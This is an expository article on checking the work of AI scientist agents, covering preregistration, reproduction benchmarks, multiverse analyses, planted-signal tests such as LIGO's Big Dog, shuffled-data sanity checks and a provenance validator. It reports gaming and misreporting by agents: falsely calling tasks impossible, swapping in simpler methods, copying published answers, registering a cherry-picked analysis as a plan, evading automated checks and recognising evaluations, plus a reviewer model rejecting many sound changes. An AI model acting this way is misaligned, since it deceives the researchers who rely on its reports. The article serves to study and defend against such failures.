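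Researchers seldom follow their analysis plans exactly. Gould and colleagues had to depart from the plan in their registered report, as did Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues. In one case, a planned step would have made it impossible to estimate the quantity of interest. In another, the planned statistical model was too complicated for the data. Both teams listed their changes, so readers can judge whether they were reasonable. An AI scientist should be free to make such changes too, as long as software compares the plan with the final analysis and prints the differences in the report.

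### When an agent can run the analyses first

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that nobody had analysed the data before then. This hardly matters for a clinical trial, because the patients' results do not exist when the plan is registered. But the Kepler data and the bird counts have been public for years, so an agent could run a thousand analyses overnight, register the most impressive one as its plan, and then repeat it and report the result as confirmation.

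Human researchers can cheat in the same way, but an agent can do so much faster and without any intention to deceive. If it runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one is significant at 0.05 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI agent that runs 1,000 tests can expect about 50 significant results by chance at the 5% threshold. Different analyses of one dataset overlap, so the real number would usually be lower, but an agent that keeps adjusting whichever analyses look promising can produce enough additional significant results to offset this.

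The safest solution is to register a claim about data that do not exist yet. The AI scientist in the bird example could predict next summer's counts in each district, and the volunteers would test the prediction without extra work. However, one summer's counts might be too noisy for a conclusive test, and this approach does not work for past events such as the supernova observed in 1987.

For existing data, the archive could withhold some records until the agent has registered its plan, much as researchers keep test data away from a model. This cannot work for data that anyone has already downloaded. A language model may also have read papers about the withheld records during its training, so withholding records that nobody has published on would be safer.

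An operator could also register the agent's log along with the plan. The log would record every analysis the agent ran, whereas a human researcher may honestly forget some of what they tried. If the registered analysis was the best of a thousand, reviewers could see that and correct for it. The log has to come from software that the agent cannot edit, and it has to cover every copy of the agent that worked on the data. An operator could still hide failed analyses by running them on another computer and submitting only the log of the last run.

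## AI agents that redo published analyses

Researchers rarely reproduce each other's work, because it takes much skilled labour and earns little credit. SCORE needed 865 researchers to test a small sample of papers. AI agents could in principle try to reproduce every paper, including those by AI scientists. How much that would help depends on how often the agents succeed and what a success or failure implies about the original claim.

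### How often agents reproduce a paper

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025), an early test, split 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the relevant paper. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, would take an expert a few minutes, and the hardest would take weeks. The agents received the data and the paper, with the answers masked, and had up to six hours. A task counted as correct only if every number fell within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

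The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 22%, or 39% counting only the best of its repeated attempts. Agents often gave up early, wrongly reporting that a task was impossible or needed too much computing. Some swapped the paper's method for a simpler one, a mistake that experts could spot but other readers might not. These models are over a year old, and a newer system has recovered 12 of 14 published measurements of Cygnus X-1, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

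*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) is a better guide to current agents. This benchmark has 93 tasks in 12 research areas, including antennas, optical chips, chemistry and robotics, but not astronomy, climate science or ecology. For each task, the agent receives a paper and the specialist software of that field, and must submit a program that repeats a key experiment. The evaluators then delete the agent's outputs, run the program again in a clean environment, and score only what this run produces, so a number that the agent merely typed into its report doesn't count.

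GPT-6 Astra did best, earning 59.08% of the available marks on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks (13.98%) and took about six hours per task. On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten systems achieved a full reproduction. The systems scored 63% on average for building the model, 62% for running it, and 43% for validation, which here means analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. In one task, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for running a simulation of a component that feeds light into an optical chip, but only 41.9% for validation.

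The exact percentages warrant some caution because the 90% mark is strict and another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the criteria that needed interpretation. The pattern is still discouraging for automatic checking, because validation is the stage at which an agent would have to notice that a simulation had run smoothly but produced the wrong answer.

Training agents specifically for replication may help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to direct a larger coding agent in redoing experiments from papers within an hour. An AI judge scored the trained model above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside its training, though its average lead was modest.

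### Why the results depend on the material supplied

Agents do much better when they can run the original code. In Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, they do this for published papers. Its organisers declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well using the Claude Code software, but it includes only papers whose code is known to work.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 machine-learning papers using whatever the researchers had released. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those with only code and data, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the papers without code, reproducing 15%. Papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons, and the four models tested were not the strongest available.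 Lack of computing power was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

Agents can still reproduce much of an analysis without the original code if the data are good. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used 48 social-science papers that people had already reproduced. An AI model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agents then had to fill in the tables from that description and the original data.

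The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones. It left about 14% of the coefficients blank, so its accuracy on signs would be roughly 78% if blanks counted as wrong.

These scores are much higher than those on PaperBenchX, but the tasks are very different. Kohler and colleagues supplied data and table templates, used only papers known to be reproducible, and gave credit for each number separately. PaperBenchX requires a whole simulation and enough evidence to support its result.

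When agents don't have the original code, many of their failures come from gaps in the paper. One paper in the social-science study did not explain which number in the data stood for Democrats. One agent wrongly guessed 100, and another correctly guessed 200. Kohler and colleagues' AI judge attributed the largest share of discrepancies to papers that described their code incompletely or wrongly, but people who audited 49 of the judge's labels could confirm only 33.

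Astronomy papers have similar gaps. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 13 papers from Nature left open at least one choice that an independent agent would need to make. They tested how such choices could change the result of another paper, which reported that a population of old stars extends about 2.7 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Milky Way (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The text allowed three definitions of the sample, two ways of treating the crowded plane of the Galaxy, and two ways of treating a known bias in the telescope's measurements. The 12 combinations gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value.

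The bias matters because astronomers compute a star's distance from its parallax, a tiny apparent shift in its position as the Earth orbits the Sun. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond. A measured parallax of 0.125 gives a distance of 8 kiloparsecs, but adding the correction of 0.02 gives 1 / 0.145, or about 6.9 kiloparsecs. The paper mentioned this correction, but the agents failed to connect it with the later calculation until they saw how much it changed the answer.

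Both kinds of reproduction are worth doing for a paper by an AI scientist. Rerunning the saved code is easy and can expose reported numbers that no run produced. Writing new code from the paper's description takes longer but can reveal that the description does not match what the original code did. Fei and colleagues found this mismatch in most of their runs.

### Running many defensible analyses

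A *multiverse analysis* runs every reasonable combination of analytic choices and reports all the results, like the 120 analyses of the bird counts. This used to take a lot of labour. One study of how much finance researchers' choices matter took 343 people the equivalent of 27 years of work.

Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar study, *When AI Analysts Disagree*, with 150 AI agents for $1,558. All the agents received the same stock-market data and the same six questions. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Both measures are defensible. The spread of answers barely changed when the agents reviewed each other's reports. It shrank after they saw the five top-rated reports, but mostly because they copied the methods in them.

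All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had used an approach based on relative changes. Running more copies of the same agent is therefore an inefficient way to find alternative analyses, and may never find some of them.

For their *agentic multiverse analysis*, Gao and Xiao divided the work among five agents. The first reproduces the published result, and the second lists the analytical choices behind it. The third rejects indefensible options and picks the appropriate significance test before anyone has seen the results. The fourth runs the analysis with the remaining combinations of options, and the fifth checks the fourth's code. Gao and Xiao applied this to ten papers from a management journal, which produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper took the agents two to five hours and cost $28 to $96.

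The agents reproduced the main result of all ten papers. But the share of analyses that gave a significant effect in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%. Five papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that their own data did not support. For example, one paper stated that leaving out a certain group made little difference, but when the agents left it out, the effect fell to about zero.

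Redoing an analysis with AI agents can also support a paper's finding. All 216 analyses of one study found a positive effect, although the most defensible estimates were typically about half the published size.

The share of alternative analyses that give a significant result is not the probability that a claim is true. Most analyses of a real effect may find nothing significant if the study is small, and many analyses of a false claim can still support it. In one paper, 91 of 192 analyses supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the supposed cause had occurred.

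The results also depend on the agents' judgement. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol never considered adjusting for an existing trend, and 46% of its analyses supported the claim, compared with 10% in the first run. Combining lists of choices from several companies' models would reduce the risk of overlooking one. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the results do not show how often published assurances fail in general.

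### Changing one choice at a time

*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) takes a narrower approach. Its *perturbation agent* starts from a finding that an agent has already reproduced and identifies up to 20 choices behind each paper's findings. It then changes one choice, keeps everything else fixed and reruns the analysis, so any change in the conclusion can be attributed to that choice.

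Changing one choice at a time also saves computing. Testing one alternative for each of 20 choices takes 20 reruns, while testing every combination would take 2²⁰, or about a million. But this method can miss changes that matter only together. In the bird example, changing the measure of spraying or adjusting for spring weather might each leave the insecticide effect at 8%, while doing both reduces it to 2%.

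Liu and colleagues tested 20 papers based on an American cancer registry. Four models ran the perturbation agent, and two coding agents looked for important choices without following its fixed procedure. Together, the six systems flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings (9.5%) because they might depend on a single choice. Of those 55 findings, 41 were each flagged by only one system.

A medical expert on the team then examined ten of the flagged cases and rejected nine. The tenth, which came from a coding agent, needs further review. In one rejected case, the perturbation agent had changed the definition of bone cancer. This added 3,974 records and made an improvement in survival significant, but the new records probably included patients with different diseases.

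So a flag is best treated as something for an expert to check. Ten cases are too few for a reliable false-alarm rate, and the study does not estimate how many important choices the agents missed. The difference from the management papers is also weak evidence about which field is more reliable, because Gao and Xiao counted every loss of significance, while Liu and colleagues looked for major changes to a conclusion.

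### What a successful reproduction shows

If an agent reproduces a result from the original data, the result is unlikely to be a typing error or a fabrication. It may still be wrong if the agent repeated a faulty method. In one of the management papers, the treatment had been assigned at random, so Gao and Xiao could redraw the assignment many times to create data in which the treatment had no effect. On these data, the paper's method still produced an average effect about four-fifths as large as the published one. An agent that followed the method exactly would have reproduced the published effect, even though most of it came from the method.

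Faults in the data can have the same result. In *A Scientific Human-Agent Reproduction Pipeline* (Birk, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an agent guided by a researcher rebuilt a program that classifies particle collisions. All three final runs closely matched the published accuracy, and each took about a working day. During development, however, the agent once loaded part of the dataset that contained the correct answers, and its automated tests did not detect this. The agent could also read the original researchers' public code and sometimes did, which makes it easier to copy their mistakes.

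An agent can also use the published number to guide its work. When Ye and colleagues left the answers in the papers, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percentage points higher by copying them. Ding and colleagues also describe agents that complete an easier task and present the result as the one requested. Rerunning the agent's program exposes most copied numbers, but it can't show whether the agent tried analyses until one gave the expected answer. In the Milky Way example, such an agent could report a perfect match without mentioning the 11 combinations that gave different results. Wang and colleagues avoided this by fixing all 12 combinations in advance and running every one.

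Hiding all the published numbers would make debugging harder. In 63 of the 400 runs in Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper, which was the most common agent error. A reasonable compromise is to show the agent intermediate values, such as the number of stars in the sample, and hide the headline result until it has submitted its analysis.

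### What a failed reproduction shows

When an agent fails, the fault may lie in the agent, the paper's description, the data or the original result. Liu and colleagues' agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims to within 5%. They classified the 420 clear failures with the help of an AI model:

| Likely cause | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent error | 48 | 11.4% |
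| Incomplete description of the analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Error in extracting or grading the claim | 20 | 4.8% |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.2% |

None of these categories covers mistakes in the original analysis, although such mistakes could be behind some of the unexplained failures. On PaperBenchX, experts had already built a working version of every task, so a failure there is mostly evidence about the agent.

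How much a failure should count against a paper depends on the agent's success rate with sound papers. Suppose 10% of published numbers do not follow from the data and the intended method, and the agent never reproduces these by accident. If it recovers a share s of the sound numbers, the chance that a number it failed to reproduce is unsound is

0.1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s)]

| Sound numbers the agent recovers | Chance that a failure means the number is unsound |
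|---|---|
| 14% | 11% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 98% | 85% |

A single failed run is a poor reason to reject a finding. If an agent's success rate is 14%, a failure raises the chance that the published number is unsound only from 10% to 11%. When Kohler and colleagues had the same agent redo an analysis, 25–32% of the paired coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Running the same agent again adds little if it tends to repeat its mistakes.

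A failure to reproduce a result is much more useful once someone finds the step where the two analyses diverge. Suppose a second agent writes its own code for the merger example and gets 0.03 solar masses of ejected gas instead of 0.05. A checker could compare the two simulations just before the stars touch, at greatest compression, and as the gas escapes. If they first differ at greatest compression, the checker can examine how each code treats very dense gas instead of reading all 30,000 lines of code.

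## Tests in which the answer is known in advance

An agent that reproduces a published number may also reproduce the mistake behind it, so researchers can test a method on cases where they already know the answer. In a *known-answer test*, an examiner plants the right answer, or makes sure that there is nothing to find, without telling the analyst. For example, an ecologist who can't look up the cause of a real bird decline can simulate a decline with a chosen cause and see whether an AI scientist identifies it. Manufactured solutions test a program in this way, and the same idea can test a whole analysis, including the judgement of the people or AI systems that carry it out.

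### A secret signal in gravitational-wave data

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out from events such as the merger of two black holes. Two LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for them together. In 2010, nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly. According to LIGO's account of that year's exercise, the analysts had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none, and seal the details in an envelope.

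On 16 September 2010 a signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. Its frequency rose as theory predicts for two black holes or neutron stars (the very dense remains of dead stars) spiraling together. Scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute and asked partner telescopes to look for an afterglow. They called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a match between the detectors. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how they shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's. A real wave reaches both sites within about a hundredth of a second, so it no longer lines up after a shift of five seconds, and any match is an accident. One hundred shifts showed only that noise would produce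 such a strong event less than once in 23 years. The team then tried every possible multiple of five seconds on four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. Five accidental matches were at least as strong as the Big Dog:

200,000 years / 5 = 40,000 years per false alarm

40,000 years / 6 ≈ 7,000 years

The team divided by six because it had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, and each search was another chance for noise to look like a signal. The estimate was cautious because all five accidental matches paired the Big Dog's signal at one site with noise at the other. When the team left out the seconds around the event, no accidental matches remained.

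Seismometers, microphones and magnetometers at the sites recorded nothing that could explain the signal. The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked it, and everyone voted that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was a fake.

The analysts had found the planted signal, but some of their conclusions did not match the answer in the envelope. They had inferred two black holes near Canis Major, while the correct answer was a black hole and a neutron star elsewhere in the sky. Within hours the team traced the mismatch to two bugs in the software that had created the signal, which used an outdated formula for the waves and had the wrong sign for one detector. When the team allowed for both bugs, the analysis gave the right values.

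The test also showed how much the result depended on the type of search. A second search looked for short bursts of any shape instead of the specific pattern of a merger. According to Hayama (2011), this search estimated that noise would produce a signal like the Big Dog once every 3.3 years. Its threshold for a detection was once every eight years, so on its own it would have missed the signal.

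Two earlier fake signals, in data from 2007, had less clear results. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that one was added while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking a LIGO site. The team's rules excluded that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The analysts had planned to look at the excluded periods separately, but they learned the answer before they did. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes the other fake, a short burst. The team estimated a chance of about 10% that noise would produce an event like it somewhere in their searches, and they neither confirmed it nor ruled it out. Leaving the question open was sensible with that much doubt, and an AI scientist should be free to do the same.

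The three secret fakes were too few to measure how often a search succeeds, so the teams also used software to add simulated signals to recorded data, about one every 100 seconds, and counted how many the search found at each strength. The secret fakes tested the scientists' decisions. According to a LIGO presentation (2017), the fakes also countered confirmation bias, because people who hoped for a discovery and people who expected a fake both had a reason to doubt themselves.

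### One climate model in place of the Earth

Climate scientists cannot add a fake signal to the climate of 2080, but they can treat a simulation as if it were the Earth, as in the test for choosing model weights. In a *perfect-model test*, they give a forecasting method only the past from one model's simulation and compare its forecast with the future in that simulation. They then repeat the test using each of the other models as the Earth.

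Suppose the AI scientist in the rainfall example has thirty climate simulations. It trains its emulator without one simulation and any closely related ones, then forecasts that simulation's rainfall at 3°C of warming, with a 90% range. After it has done this for all thirty, about 27 of the ranges should contain the right value. If only 18 do, the ranges are too narrow, and the range around the published figure of 15% less rain is probably too narrow as well.

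Dixon, Lanzante and colleagues (2016) ran a test of this kind in *Evaluating the stationarity assumption in statistically downscaled climate projections*. Downscaling adds local detail to the coarse output of a climate model, using a relationship learned from past observations. They used detailed output from a climate model in place of observations, and a blurred version of that output as the coarse forecast. They trained a downscaling method on the simulated past, applied it to the late 21st century, and compared the result with the detailed output for that period. The method did worst along coasts, in summer and under stronger warming. A test on past data alone could not have revealed how much its accuracy would fall in a warmer climate. A method that passes can still be wrong about the Earth, because the simulations may share errors.

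### Simulated birds and simulated volunteers

Ecologists use a similar test that also includes the observer's errors. Zurell, Berger and colleagues (2010) describe it in *The virtual ecologist approach*. An ecologist simulates a population, then simulates a survey of it with realistic gaps and mistakes. An analyst receives only the survey, and the ecologist compares the analyst's conclusions with the full simulated population.

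The survey errors can create a trend by themselves. If volunteers notice 60% of the birds on their routes in 1995 but only 45% in 2020, perhaps because many have lost some hearing, the counts fall by 25% even if the number of birds stays the same. An AI scientist that has only analysed perfect simulated counts may not consider this possibility.

A virtual ecologist can also test the claim about insecticides. The examiner simulates 100 countrysides in which hedge removal causes the whole decline and spraying is harmless, but the farmers who spray most also remove most hedges. The examiner then simulates another 100 in which insecticides are the cause. In both sets the volunteers miss some birds, skip some years and abandon routes where few birds are left. Suppose the AI scientist, which doesn't know which set it is looking at, gives these answers:

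| True cause in the simulation | Times the AI scientist blames insecticides |
|---|---|
| Insecticides | 90 of 100 |
| Hedge removal | 70 of 100 |

The AI scientist correctly blamed insecticides in 90 of the 100 cases where they were the cause, but the other 100 cases are needed to interpret that result, because it wrongly blamed insecticides in 70 of them. If both causes seemed equally likely beforehand, a report that blames insecticides raises their probability only from 50% to 90 / (90 + 70), or about 56%.

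### Planted signals, planted absences and hidden results

The LIGO and Virgo searches combined three techniques that detect different errors. The fake signals tested whether the teams would notice a signal that was present. The time shifts were a *planted absence*, data in which the examiner has destroyed any real effect, so that everything the analyst finds is a false alarm. The teams also used *blinded analysis*, in which analysts fix their method before they see the real result. In the 2007 burst search, they set every threshold using only time-shifted data and simulations before looking at the real data, and aimed for at most about 0.05 false alarms per search.

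| Technique | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Overlooking a real effect or measuring it wrongly | Finding effects in noise |
| Planted absence | Finding effects in noise | Overlooking real effects, or blaming the wrong cause for them |
| Blinded analysis | Adjusting the method until it gives the desired answer | Honest mistakes in the method |

A planted absence, meaning data from which the effect has been removed, has to keep the other ordinary features of the data. Shifting one detector's data in time relative to another's keeps all the bursts of noise and removes only the real matches between the two sites. If an ecologist shuffled every bird count separately, the result would lack the slow trends that real counts have, and the test would be too easy. Swapping complete spraying histories between districts would be better, but it would also break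 the link between spraying and hedge removal, so the test would not reveal an analysis that confused the effects of the two.

Fa and Culjak told two agents to reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression. Blinding would have made this harder. If software had hidden the real depression scores until each agent had submitted its final code, neither could have chosen an analysis based on its result. But an agent trying to find no effect could still have chosen a small sample without seeing any results.

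### Comparing Kosmos's claims with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses from the AI scientist Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, one of which named two genes. For each claim, they repeated the analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes, which should have no special connection to the outcome.

| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
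|---|---|---|---|
| Five genes that respond to DNA damage predict the later response of genes controlled by p53, a protein that protects damaged cells | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
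| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | Ranked 61.3% of pairs of patients correctly | 1.66% | Plausible but uncertain |

The prostate result shows why comparing a set of genes with random sets is useful. By an ordinary significance test, the twelve genes clearly predicted the return of the cancer (p = 0.007). But 37% of random sets of twelve genes had at least as large an effect on the estimated risk, probably because many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells divide. The twelve genes contain information about the patients' prospects, but other genes may contain much of the same information.

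Two of the verdicts are too confident. Four cell lines are too few to refute much, since even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 possible orderings, or about 8% of the time. "Unsupported" would be more accurate. The strength of the evidence for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos found it. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 80 would do at least as well as CDO1, so if Kosmos searched them all, it was almost certain to find one like it. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos, and testing the gene properly would require other cell lines.

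### Giving an agent shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues tested what an AI scientist reports when there is nothing to find, which the Kosmos audit of finished claims did not show. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a version with every column shuffled separately. They also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names or whether the question began with a hint that the answer was yes.

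For five datasets, the agent clearly answered yes on the real data and gave different answers on the shuffled data. For another five, its average answer was no. For the remaining dataset, on Californian schools, its answers averaged 55.8 but varied widely and overlapped too much with those for the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a positive answer was not well supported for six of the eleven datasets, though on five of those six the agent mostly did not give one. The greater danger is that someone runs the agent once, gets an unusual yes and publishes it. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its answers were.

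Two hundred runs per question may be too many for routine work, but a few runs on shuffled data are still worthwhile. If an AI scientist reports a convincing cause of the bird decline from shuffled records, reviewers can skip its report on the real records.

### Laws hidden in simulated worlds

Several benchmarks now test whether AI systems can find a scientific law built into a simulation. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent has a limited number of rounds to experiment with particles that obey a hidden force law. Its score depends on how well it predicts new trajectories and on whether its explanation agrees with one written by people. In an optional mode, the particles start at random positions, so that researchers can tell whether poor results come from poor experiments or poor reasoning.

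In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two versions of each of 118 problems from six disciplines. One version uses real data, and the model has to find a formula that fits unseen measurements better than the published ones do. The other uses a simulator governed by a new variant of a published formula, because a language model may remember the original. The simulator adds noise modelled on the real data. On one task about how materials absorb light, all fourteen models recovered the familiar formula, but none found the added terms. GPT-6 did best overall and recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems.

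This design gives some evidence on whether success with planted answers carries over to real data. Across the fourteen models, average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.83, so models that did better in the simulated worlds generally did better on real data too. But across individual problems, GPT-6's two scores had a correlation of only 0.06. GPT-5.5 beat the published formula on the real record of carbon dioxide in the air but found only the general trend in the simulated version. On the problem of how crystals bend light, it recovered the whole hidden law in the simulated version but did worse than the published formula on real measurements.

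Skill may still carry over from the simulations to real data despite the low correlation. Huang and colleagues scored the structure of formulas in the simulations but their predictions on the real data, and a formula can predict well without having the right structure. Even so, a benchmark like this is more useful for choosing an AI scientist than for deciding whether to believe one of its findings.

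### Why success may not carry over

A planted case may be easier than a real one. Grosso and colleagues value simulations because they let researchers test a complete analysis under known conditions, but warn that missing physics or a badly described detector can bias every later step. The danger is greatest when the examiner and the analyst share assumptions. If an examiner uses the AI scientist's own merger code to simulate a flash of light, and the AI scientist uses the same code to infer the mass of the ejected gas, it will probably get the right answer even if the code has the physics wrong. A flash computed with a different code is a harder and fairer test. The Big Dog was accidentally such a test, because its creators had used an older formula than the analysts. The search still found the signal, but the analysts misjudged what had produced it.

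An AI system may also recognise a test and work more carefully than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to come from a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Today's models are probably better at this. The LIGO analysts knew that some signals might be fake, but any given signal might have been the first real detection, so they had to treat it as real. An operator could create the same uncertainty for an AI scientist by mixing planted datasets with its normal work, in the same format, and keeping the list of plants where the system cannot read it.

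The operator would need quite a few plants. If an AI scientist correctly finds nothing in 20 out of 20 planted absences, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 successes in a row, the limit falls to about 1%. People could never keep up with so many secret tests, but an AI scientist can, provided that the examiner can produce enough convincing plants.

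### When the answer key is wrong

A known-answer test also fails if the examiner's answer is wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable.

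These were *false rejections*, in which a check turns down correct work. They become a larger share of all rejections as AI systems improve. Suppose 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answer as the key:

| Share of problems the system solves | Mismatches in which the system was right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 75% |

An examiner can safely blame a weak system for most mismatches with the answer key, but should recheck the key before blaming a strong one.

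Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many false rejections in older benchmarks. Physicists examined answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks based on public exercises, they blamed the question, the key or the grading software in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in four. One grading program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6P/18. After the physicists repaired or removed faulty questions in a condensed matter set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

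The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, so they would not have noticed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Such matches are unlikely when the answer is a long number, unless the model and the key share a source of error. Some experts who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve them. To catch shared mistakes, examiners also need to recheck a random sample of the answers they marked correct.

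## Tracing reported numbers to code and data

When an AI scientist's answer looks wrong, a checker needs to know how the system got it. *Provenance* is the record of which data and which run of which code produced a reported number. In the merger example, the provenance of the 0.05 solar masses would include the code version, the input file, the run, and where the value appears in the output. With that record, a checker could confirm in minutes that the number came from a real simulation.

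Provenance helps a checker find run errors, such as invented data, but a number with a complete record can still contain a world error, for example if the simulation that produced it has the physics wrong.

### Which numbers may enter a report

In November 2026, Zhou presented an X-ray astronomy pipeline that enforces provenance with software instead of relying on instructions to the agents. It analyses data from IXPE, a satellite that measures the polarisation of X-rays (how strongly and in which direction their waves line up). Some agents search the literature and others analyse the data, and each can finish its task only by submitting a report.

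A program called the validator then checks every number in the report. It accepts a number only if the number appears in the human's request or in a cited output of a tool from the pipeline's toolkit, or if the report gives its location in a cited paper. Numbers from improvised command-line sessions, failed runs, synthetic data or web pages don't count. The validator also compares each cited output with its recorded hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a report fails, the agent gets it back with the reasons.

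In one run, none of the toolkit's tools could fit a required model to the data, so an analyst agent did the fit in a command-line session. The lead agent left out the two resulting values because the fit did not subtract background X-rays, and the validator's rules would have excluded them anyway. The final report listed both as not measured.

Numbers from papers get the weakest check. The validator does not compare them with the paper, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. An agent could therefore misquote a paper and still pass.

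If the agents need a tool that does not exist yet, a coding agent writes it. The tool has to pass seven automatic checks, one of which searches comments and other text for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "placeholder" and "in production this would". A language model from a different company than the coding agent's model then checks whether the code does what the lead agent requested and has adequate tests. Analyses can use the tool once it passes both stages. A human decides later whether to add it to a trusted collection, so an analysis may depend on a tool that no human has read.

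### Testing the checks with planted defects

Zhou gave these checks a known-answer test, with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that contained no planted defect. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a suspicious phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Invented values, without one | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong result that the tool's own test exposes | 4 | 4 | none left |
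| Wrong result that the tool's own test misses | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing test file or tool description | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 65 | 18 | 46 |

The automatic checks rarely caught anything that they were not specifically looking for. Without the reviewer, 46 of the 65 defects got through.

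The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, also rejected 40 of the 69 changes that had no planted defect. Rejecting changes at random at that rate would have stopped about 27 of the 47 defects it saw, so it matters whether it rejected the defects for the right reasons. Another language model compared the reviewer's stated reasons with the planted defects and found that they matched in 44 of 46 cases.

Many of the 40 rejections were arguably justified. The reviewer mostly objected that the tests were incomplete, and Zhou found that most such objections from OpenAI's models pointed to real weaknesses. But the rejections used up attempts, and the coding agent had only five for each tool. When Claude Sonnet 5 was the coding agent, it ran out of attempts in three of ten trials.

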